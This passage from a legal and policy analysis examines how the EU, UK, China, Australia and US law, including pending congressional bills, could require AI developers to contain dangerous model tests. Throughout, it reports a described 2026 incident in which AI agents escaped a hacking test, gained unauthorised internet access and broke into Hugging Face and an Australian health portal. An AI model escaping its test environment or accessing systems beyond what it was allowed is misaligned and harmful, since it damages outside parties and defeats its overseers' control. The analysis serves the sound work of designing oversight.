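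The Act is harder to apply to models, because it refers only to placing them on the market. But under its preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo considers this the more persuasive argument. To get useful work from a model, a developer usually has to give it tools, code and computing power, which makes it part of a system.

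The preamble makes an exception for a model used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Pistillo also points to an odd result of the narrower reading. If the Act covered internal systems but exempted those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the less capable AI and leave out the most capable.

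The argument that the Act doesn't cover models during development relies on its exclusions for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

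Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments more leniently than research to improve a product. On this view, the exemption would cover a small model that a company trains to study deception, but not a model that speeds up work on its next product. Chemicals law also requires scientific research to take place "under controlled conditions", with measures to limit people's exposure. A hacking test that gives agents access to the public internet would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

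Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. CERN's particle collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. A company running a hacking test may not need the scientific exemption anyway, because the exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing for any purpose. Pistillo would bring most internal use under the Act, but he concludes that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside it.

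Suppose a US company tests an unreleased model in an American data centre, with no European staff on the project and no plans to sell the model in Europe. The company has put nothing into service in the EU. If an agent escaped and broke into a French company, the Commission could argue that the system's output had been used in the EU. But the AI Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" there, and the US company did not intend the break-in.

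The Commission might also make the weak argument that the test became a real-world one when the agent reached the internet, since Article 2(8) does not exclude testing "in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a way to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory, which suggests a deliberate trial. The Act therefore almost certainly does not cover this test, however poorly the company isolates the model.

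If the company later sold the model in Europe, the Commission could ask how the company had contained it during testing, because the Code calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. A developer that plans to sell in Europe therefore has some reason to isolate its tests properly from the start.

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before the break-in. If European customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was no longer testing it "prior to" release, and Article 55 probably applied. OpenAI might reply that the version in the test, with some safeguards switched off, was a separate model that it never put on the market. The attack also involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the exclusion for testing is a much better defence for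 that model.

Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48. The Commission can publish its own interpretation, but the EU's courts would make the final decision if a developer challenged it.

Virkkunen has also said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as quoted in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is sensible advice for products, but OpenAI's research model caused damage without being on the market.

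### The United Kingdom, China and Australia

The United Kingdom has a well-funded testing body with no legal power over developers. The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it an initial £100 million, several times the annual budget of CAISI, its American counterpart. The institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, but it cannot demand a model, enter a laboratory or halt a test.

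In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election, but a government update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The UK is in a better position to impose containment than most countries outside the United States, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could regulate tests there without claiming authority over what companies do abroad. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a containment law would not face the kind of constitutional challenge possible in the United States.

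China has detailed AI rules, but most concern services for the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to control content, and require some providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a hacking test on an unreleased model.

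China's research ethics rules come closer. Since December 2023, they have required an extra expert review of certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that carry safety or health risks. A review committee could ask how researchers would contain such a system, but the rules don't set a standard for isolation. A government-backed safety framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but companies don't have to follow it. But the written law is a poor guide to what the Chinese government could do. Officials routinely summon executives and tell them to change their practices, and a Chinese developer would have little chance of resisting such an instruction in court.

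Australia can be harmed by a model whose developer it does not regulate. An OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the people who could have contained it worked for OpenAI, an American company. Bot Mutiny includes the incident in its tracker of OpenAI's rogue agents.

Australian criminal law covers some hacking from abroad if the results occur in Australia. But its offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Like American prosecutors, Australian prosecutors would have difficulty proving that about anyone at OpenAI. Australian privacy law might help if an agent had collected patients' records, since it requires foreign companies that do business in Australia to collect personal information by lawful and fair means. A breach could lead to an investigation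 and a penalty afterwards, but the law would not let Australian officials inspect OpenAI's test environment beforehand.

Australia considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute that cannot compel developers to cooperate. Parliament could follow the EU and attach containment conditions to selling AI in Australia, but Australia's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer would lose less by leaving. Without such a law, the Australian government can use its contracts as leverage, ask OpenAI to change its testing, or ask the US government to intervene, which would need its own legal power to make OpenAI comply.

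### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started to plan for an AI escape that crosses their borders. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

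The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. American officials could use the channel to explain that the agents had escaped from a test, and the two governments could share technical details to help stop the agents. Chinese officials might doubt the explanation, but they would hear it before deciding how to respond.

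The channel gives neither government authority over the other's developers, so American officials cannot use it to inspect a Chinese laboratory. It also gives them no new powers over American laboratories. The channel cannot work faster than the companies' own investigations. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and until then the US government could not have learned from OpenAI who was responsible.

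The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear war. Both governments owned their weapons and could order their officers to report accidents. But American frontier models belong to private companies, and the White House demands that these companies report security incidents but has set no penalty for failing to do so.

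## What limits would the Constitution and the courts place on a mandate?

A court could strike down an American containment mandate because Congress never gave the agency the power to issue it, or because the Constitution forbids some part of it even if Congress has authorized it. Lack of statutory power is the greater danger for an agency acting alone, though Congress could fix that with a new statute. Most of the constitutional objections can be answered, but the specimen rule would need some redrafting first.

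### A new rule under an old statute

If the FTC issued the specimen rule under its existing power over unfair practices, a court reviewing the rule would decide for itself whether the statute allows it. Courts used to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

An agency can still try to persuade the courts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI regulation might fare in court, write that it helps if the agency's reading of the statute is thorough, well reasoned and consistently held. The FTC would do fairly well on consistency because of its long record of computer-security cases. BIS would do badly if it relied on the theory behind the Anthropic letter, which is hard to reconcile with its published opinions on cloud software.

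The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle because it requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a climate rule that would have pushed coal plants to cut output or subsidise cleaner power. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on its authority to set the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court did not accept that Congress had meant this phrase to let the agency restructure the energy market.

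The Justices returned to the major questions doctrine in February 2026, when they struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, counts at least five Justices, and probably six, who would apply the doctrine only to a claim of power that is unprecedented, transforms the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. A majority also treats the doctrine as a guide to the best reading of a statute, not as an extra hurdle for the government.

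Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system for licensing frontier models. They are probably right about licensing, but a rule that only required isolated hacking tests would be easier to defend. The FTC could describe it as another security rule that would cost far less than reorganising the power industry. A power to halt training at the country's most valuable AI companies looks much more like a transformation of the agency's role. If the FTC issued the whole specimen rule, the suspension power would be the part most likely to fail.

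In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts rejected the idea that national security would excuse the government from the major questions doctrine. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," he wrote, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Three dissenters would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. The three liberal Justices voted against the tariffs on an ordinary reading of the statute, without relying on the doctrine, so the government could conceivably avoid it and still lose.

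### What a new statute would solve

Neither the major questions doctrine nor *Loper Bright* prevents Congress from requiring containment. Its power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers companies that spend billions of dollars on products, test them on networked computers and sell them nationwide. Congress would overcome the major questions objection by naming unreleased models, internal use and suspension orders in the statute. *Loper Bright* left Congress free to delegate discretion expressly, so it could direct an agency to define terms such as "unauthorised system".

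Courts would still review how the agency used that discretion. They set aside rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", such as when an agency ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence. Because there is no agreed standard for isolation, the agency would have to explain carefully why it chose a particular level.

Mark and Scher worry more about delay. Besides public comment, a major rule normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each. The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another approval process when an agency asks ten or more persons the same questions. They estimate that this process takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. An agency could not avoid it by arguing that there are fewer than ten frontier developers, because federal regulations treat any reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as meeting the ten-person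 threshold.

The paper recommends that Congress exempt AI rules from all these procedures. That would save time, but public comments help an agency find mistakes and show a court that it considered the alternatives. Congress could avoid much of this tradeoff by writing basic isolation terms, such as "no route to the internet", into the statute. Those terms don't need a year of rulemaking, though a graded standard for internal deployment probably does.

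### Is containment a restriction on speech?

Developers would probably argue that computer code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court agreed that his source code was speech, and so did a federal appeals panel in 1999. The panel expressly left open whether object code had the same protection. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

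A more recent case involved a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give files for 3D-printed guns to people who were not licensed gun manufacturers (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, *Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a federal appeals court ruled in February 2026 against the company that published the files (Krause, 2026). The court said the First Amendment covers some code, but "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use does not" qualify, according to Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit* (2026), an article on a gun-rights website. The company had not shown that its files were expressive. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether code that communicates is protected without further proof.

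Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train a model as speech, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They do not expect courts to protect model weights, because nobody reads weights to learn someone's ideas. They think the text a model produces is probably protected as the speech of the person using it, but not as the model's own.

The specimen rule would survive even if courts held that the First Amendment protects algorithms, weights and test results, because it would only control what a model could reach while the company tested it. The developer could still publish all three on the day of the test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. It held that the First Amendment did not apply because the illegal conduct had nothing to do with selling books.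 An agent's break-in at Hugging Face was likewise not an attempt to communicate.

### Prior restraint

A mandate would face greater constitutional risk if it stopped people from publishing. Courts presume that such restrictions, called prior restraints, are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two of the Justices in the majority would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In a rare exception in 1979, a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

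*Governing AI R&D* applies these cases to two policies. The first would classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for information about nuclear weapons design, which can be secret from the moment someone creates it. Mark and Scher conclude that banning publication of such research would be a classic prior restraint, and they doubt that speculative dangers could justify it.

The second policy would require a licence before a company trained or released a model. They think this could survive if the law included four safeguards:

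- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- prompt decisions;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

These safeguards come from cases about film censors and permits for parades or businesses. A court might not require all of them if it found the law content-neutral, meaning that the law applied regardless of the message. The government would then have to show only that the law was substantially related to an important interest. A content-based law would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The authors think licensing might face this stricter test because examiners would judge a model largely by the text it produces.

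A containment rule looks vulnerable to the same argument, because the specimen rule covers tests of whether a model can help build weapons, and an examiner might have to read the model's answers to find out. But under a licensing system, a bad answer could keep the model off the market, whereas under the specimen rule the subject of the test determines only where the company may run it. Regulating a company's procedures, as Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, also makes a rule easier to defend, since a procedure can apply whatever the model says. A rule that required developers to train models to refuse certain questions would be much harder to defend.

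Even if a judge applied the First Amendment, the government would have a good chance of winning. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but accepted the government's national-security concerns about data collection. An isolation rule would burden speech far less. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than was imagined in the Pentagon Papers case, but it gives the government evidence of why isolation matters.

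The suspension power raises a more serious speech objection. If an agency halted training for six months, the developer could argue that the government had delayed everything people might have created with the model. Congress could easily reduce this risk by including the four licensing safeguards. It should also leave researchers free to publish papers about how models escape, because a secrecy order is the kind of speech restraint courts are least willing to accept.

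A carefully drafted law would not protect an official who used it to punish a critic. If an agency inspected one outspoken company every week but not its rivals, that company could claim unconstitutional retaliation, as Anthropic did in its California case against the Pentagon. Mark and Scher advise regulators to document each company's violations so they can justify treating companies differently.

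### Can government require companies to report failures?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and AI companies have begun to invoke it against disclosure laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and argued that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

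In March 2026, the judge refused to block the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that was not enough for a preliminary injunction. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not hold the law constitutional. xAI took the dispute to the federal appeals court for the western states, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

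That appeals court has been sceptical of some disclosure laws. In 2024, it ruled for the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. This argument is stronger against laws that make AI developers publish their views on catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does, than against a duty to tell an agency within 72 hours that an AI agent entered someone else's server. That report would contain facts about an event, like an airline's accident report.

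A useful report might reveal trade secrets about how a company's security works. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no claim to compensation for data it submitted when the law didn't promise secrecy. A containment statute should therefore state from the start what officials may publish. It could keep network diagrams confidential and still let the agency announce that an escape had occurred.

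### Inspection without a warrant

The specimen rule would let inspectors examine a test environment and its logs "at any time", and this provision is the one most likely to fail as written. The Fourth Amendment protects business premises, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the employer refused to let them in.

Closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect frequent inspections, are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which involved a car-dismantling yard, the Court set three conditions for inspections without warrants. The government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant.

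AI developers could argue strongly that the exception doesn't cover them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car dismantling. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel does not pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government could argue that testing a model's hacking skill does pose such a risk. But frontier AI has no long history of close regulation, and Congress cannot create one by passing its first containment law.

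Inspectors ordinarily don't need to suspect that a company has broken the law to get an administrative warrant. They can instead show a judge that they chose the company under a neutral inspection plan, such as two unannounced visits a year to every covered developer. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company first, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

Continuous access to logs would be harder to arrange. Under *Patel*, a business must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing. A statute could give developers a few days to object to a standing order for log access and make the order enforceable once a judge approved it. Inspectors could still act without a warrant in an emergency, such as if AI agents were attacking a hospital and there was no time to find a judge.

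### Emergency stops, lost income and fines

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to follow fair procedures, usually notice and a hearing, before it takes away someone's property. Judges decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of further safeguards. Stopping a training run can leave thousands of expensive chips idle, so a developer has a large private interest.

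Still, officials have long been able to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food this way. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer match. In that case, the Court upheld a law that required federal inspectors to halt mining at once if it created an imminent danger to the public. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days.

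A containment law could copy this approach by letting the agency halt a test immediately for a short period, giving the company a hearing within days, and requiring stronger evidence for a longer suspension. A judge might find the specimen rule's suspension power unfair because the rule sets no threshold of danger and provides no hearing, but both could easily be added.

A developer might also demand compensation for the delay. It would probably lose if the halt lasted only as long as the repairs, since it would keep the model and could resume work. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

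If Congress wants an agency to be able to fine companies, it would be safer requiring the agency to sue in federal court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. An older decision allows a workplace safety agency to fine employers without a jury, and containment fines arguably resemble those, but lawyers disagree about how much of that decision survives. Having to sue would delay fines but need not delay an order to stop.

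### Private assessors and public power

If Congress required a private assessor's certificate, a developer could also object that the requirement gives government power to a business with no duty to the public.

The Supreme Court considered delegation to both agencies and private bodies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission calculate their contributions. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It kept its long-standing test, under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and found that the private company only advised the Commission.

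*What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the Supreme Court has not struck down a law under this test in about 90 years. But Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. A law that merely told an agency to "make AI safe" would invite a legal challenge, while one that specified isolation, reporting and the grounds for suspension would be fairly secure.

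The ruling leaves more doubt about private assessors, because an assessor who can block a test has more power than a company that calculates contributions. The Court has never formally recognised a separate ban on delegating power to private bodies, and Justice Jackson doubted that one exists. Three days after the decision, the Court told lower courts to reconsider challenges to a private authority that writes safety rules for horseracing.

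Congress could deal with this by keeping the agency in charge of setting the standard, approving the assessors and hearing appeals from developers that failed an assessment. The agency could also overrule a certificate that an assessor granted too easily. A law that automatically made the industry's own standards binding would be riskier, since companies might then be writing rules for their competitors.

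### A regulator the President can dismiss

Congress would have more trouble making the regulator independent. For 90 years it could protect the heads of many commissions from being fired over policy disagreements. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. The Court reasoned that officials exercise executive power when they write binding rules, decide cases against private parties or sue on the government's behalf, so the President must be able to remove them at will.

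The same day, the Court let Congress keep protecting Federal Reserve governors from removal without cause because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Congress could still model the agency's examinations of companies on the Fed's, but it probably could not give the agency the Fed's independence.

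This would make a containment mandate depend heavily on whoever was President, though it doesn't make the mandate unconstitutional. A President could dismiss a regulator who halted a favoured company's training run, or press one to target a company that had criticised the White House. The Court also left open whether the President can directly remove lower-ranking officials, who might include the chief inspector.

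The Congressional Research Service describes some partial substitutes. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that included someone from the opposition party. Under such a rule, however, a commission with too many vacancies could not act to stop an escaped model. Congress could address this by letting a single official order a halt for a few days and requiring a commission vote to extend it.

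Congress could also leave officials little discretion, for example by requiring an inspection after every reported escape, and it could let state attorneys general enforce the law in federal court. State attorneys general already enforce some federal consumer laws, including the one on children's online privacy, and the President cannot fire them. But they could usually act only after learning of a violation, and only the federal agency's inspectors could find an open internet connection before a test began.

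## What would the bills before Congress add?

Congress could give a federal agency clear authority over containment, and members of both parties introduced AI safety bills in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act would add the most. It would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours and would let the Commerce Secretary halt work on a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has used. But none of the bills described here would itself require a company to isolate a hacking test.

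None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

### The bills compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text of one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the pair had already released. The House referred the bill to two committees, with Energy and Commerce in the lead. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

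Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day. The Stop Rogue AI Act followed in September. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were expected to introduce it on 3 September, but Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives the date as 9 September.

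Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part.

| Bill | Legal reach over unreleased models | Binding rules | Inspection | Stop order | Punishment | Staff and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
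| FRONTIER Act | Yes, including development and internal use | Minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks | Licensed assessors can examine the largest developers' systems; officials see the assessors' reports | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying a stop order, and prison if wilful | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; assessors the company pays |
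| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | A shutdown capability | Subpoenas; site visits to check that a company obeyed an order | Yes, after an incident | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying an order | CISA |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | For information | Taking part in government testing | Code, data and weights on request | A bar on deployment, not on testing | At least $1 million a day | Department of Energy |
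| Stop Rogue AI Act | Guidance on AI agents inside an organisation | None; NIST writes standards but cannot enforce them | Not a NIST power | Not a NIST power | Not a NIST power | NIST |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The new agency would then have to decide how companies should contain their models. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to access secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on whether a model has to meet every criterion or only some.

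Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that bears more directly on containment. It would make it a crime for AI company employees to disable technical safeguards. That might deter an engineer from opening a forbidden connection, but someone would first have to decide which safeguards a company must have.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require before a failure

The U.S. House bill would require a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years to publish a safety framework and follow it. The bill lists what the framework must cover, including the security of model weights and the response to incidents, but the list does not include isolating models during dangerous tests.

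Officials might be able to add test environments themselves. The new Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these must "at a minimum" address the listed subjects, which suggests that they can address others. A developer would reply that Congress chose the list deliberately. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", which would support the developer's argument. Congress could settle the matter by adding a line about test environments to the list.

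Developers classed as "very large" would also need a licensed outside assessor. To qualify, a company must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The assessor would report at least every six months. It would go further than an Illinois auditor, with access to systems and staff and a duty to judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate.

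However, the bill treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits are greater. This is a poor way to judge isolation, because a company could argue that a hacking test helps defenders enough to justify running it in a poorly isolated sandbox. A better standard would be whether the company could remove most of the risk cheaply. Disconnecting a test from the internet usually costs little compared with training a frontier model.

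If an assessor recommended a repair, the company would have to respond in writing within 14 days. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but it does not list failing to make the repair as a violation. The assessor would have to rely on publicity or, if the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

### What its emergency orders could stop

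An emergency order from the Secretary could cover development and internal use as well as release, and set conditions based on "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, it could let OpenAI continue training a model but forbid hacking tests in any environment with a route to the internet. Such an order would impose most of the specimen rule's isolation requirement on one company.

The Secretary could use this power before anyone was hurt, but only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in California's law. A poorly isolated test would not meet that threshold by itself. Congress could choose a lower one.

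The Secretary can first suspend a model with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if the danger is too close to allow it. This order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.

The bill defines a frontier model the same way the state laws do, and that definition, read literally, excludes partly trained models. A judge might well reject the literal reading in this bill, because it would give the word "development" much less effect.

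Trahan's office says the bill's limits on state disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting rules are aimed at laws such as California's SB 53. Supporters want national rules, and Representative Scott Peters, in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". But a rule requiring developers to keep hacking tests offline would not be a disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting rule, so California could probably still enact that part of the specimen rule.

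### What the other bills would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would set a standard that companies must meet before a failure, but the standard covers stopping a system, not containing it. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring companies to be able to shut a system down, stop it producing output and cut off its users. The department would act through CISA and could order a shutdown only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred".

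The bill covers unreleased models much more weakly than products already in customers' hands. For a product that malfunctions after release, it is the "commonsense safeguard" that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But a company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, no new model could qualify in its first year. If it means a company's AI systems in general, OpenAI would be covered, but its research prototypes might not be. The bill directs CISA to update these definitions by rule, so the agency could fix the problem.

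The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for AI agents, which Crowell & Moring says would include several layers of security. The standards could be in place before a failure, but NIST cannot make anyone follow them. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office says the bill is meant to help businesses and federal agencies see rogue agents in their own networks. That might have helped Hugging Face detect an intruder, but the standards would help contain OpenAI's agents only if OpenAI applied them to its own test environments.

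### Would either House bill have stopped the July attack?

The table shows what the specimen rule, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each have required of OpenAI if all three had been fully in force by May 2026.

| Date | Specimen rule | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | An assessor tries to break the isolation; no certificate, no test | A published framework and regular outside assessments | A working shutdown control |
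| 26 May: agents in training runs get unauthorised internet access | Report by about 29 May; the agency can suspend the work until OpenAI restores isolation | Report by about 29 May, if this is a "loss of control" | Report by about 10 June, if the bill covers a model in training |
| 5 July: staff find that agents control an internal service | Report by about 8 July | Report by about 8 July, on the same condition | Report by about 20 July, unless the exemption for testing applies |
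| 20 July: OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | Report by about 23 July | Report by about 23 July | Report by about 4 August, unless the exemption for testing applies |

The FRONTIER Act would have closed the gap in California's reporting law. The bill counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and its 72-hour reporting period begins when the company has facts to support "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not wait for its investigation to end. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued in May that a few agents browsing the internet did not amount to one.

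If OpenAI had reported, the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment of its systems. An assessor might have found the outside connection in the weeks before the attack, but the bill sets no deadline for the assessment. The Secretary probably could not have stopped the tests in May, because nothing yet pointed to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The case for stopping them would have been stronger after 700 agents had broken into another company, but OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until the attack was over. An order at that point could only have prevented another attack.

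The AI Kill Switch Act would have done less. OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June and advised that the run did not need to stop, so a better means of shutting it down would not have helped. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that an environment is no longer controlled once hundreds of agents have left it. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

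The exemption makes sense because researchers need to provoke bad behaviour inside a sandbox without reporting every success. But it should apply only inside the sandbox. Congress could set that limit by covering any test in which the system affects a computer outside the test environment.

### What the developers want

Anthropic has proposed three versions of federal regulation in six months. Its June framework would have let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

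By October Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower power to stop models. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a near-term risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act requires. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

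Critics said the draft let technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts", according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). This is partly unfair because the threshold applies to harm that officials can foresee, so they could act before anyone died. But the critics have a point about smaller dangers, because under both this draft and the FRONTIER Act the government could not use the stop power against a model likely to injure 40 people.

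On 30 November, Amodei published an essay that went well beyond the draft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out his five principles for legislation:

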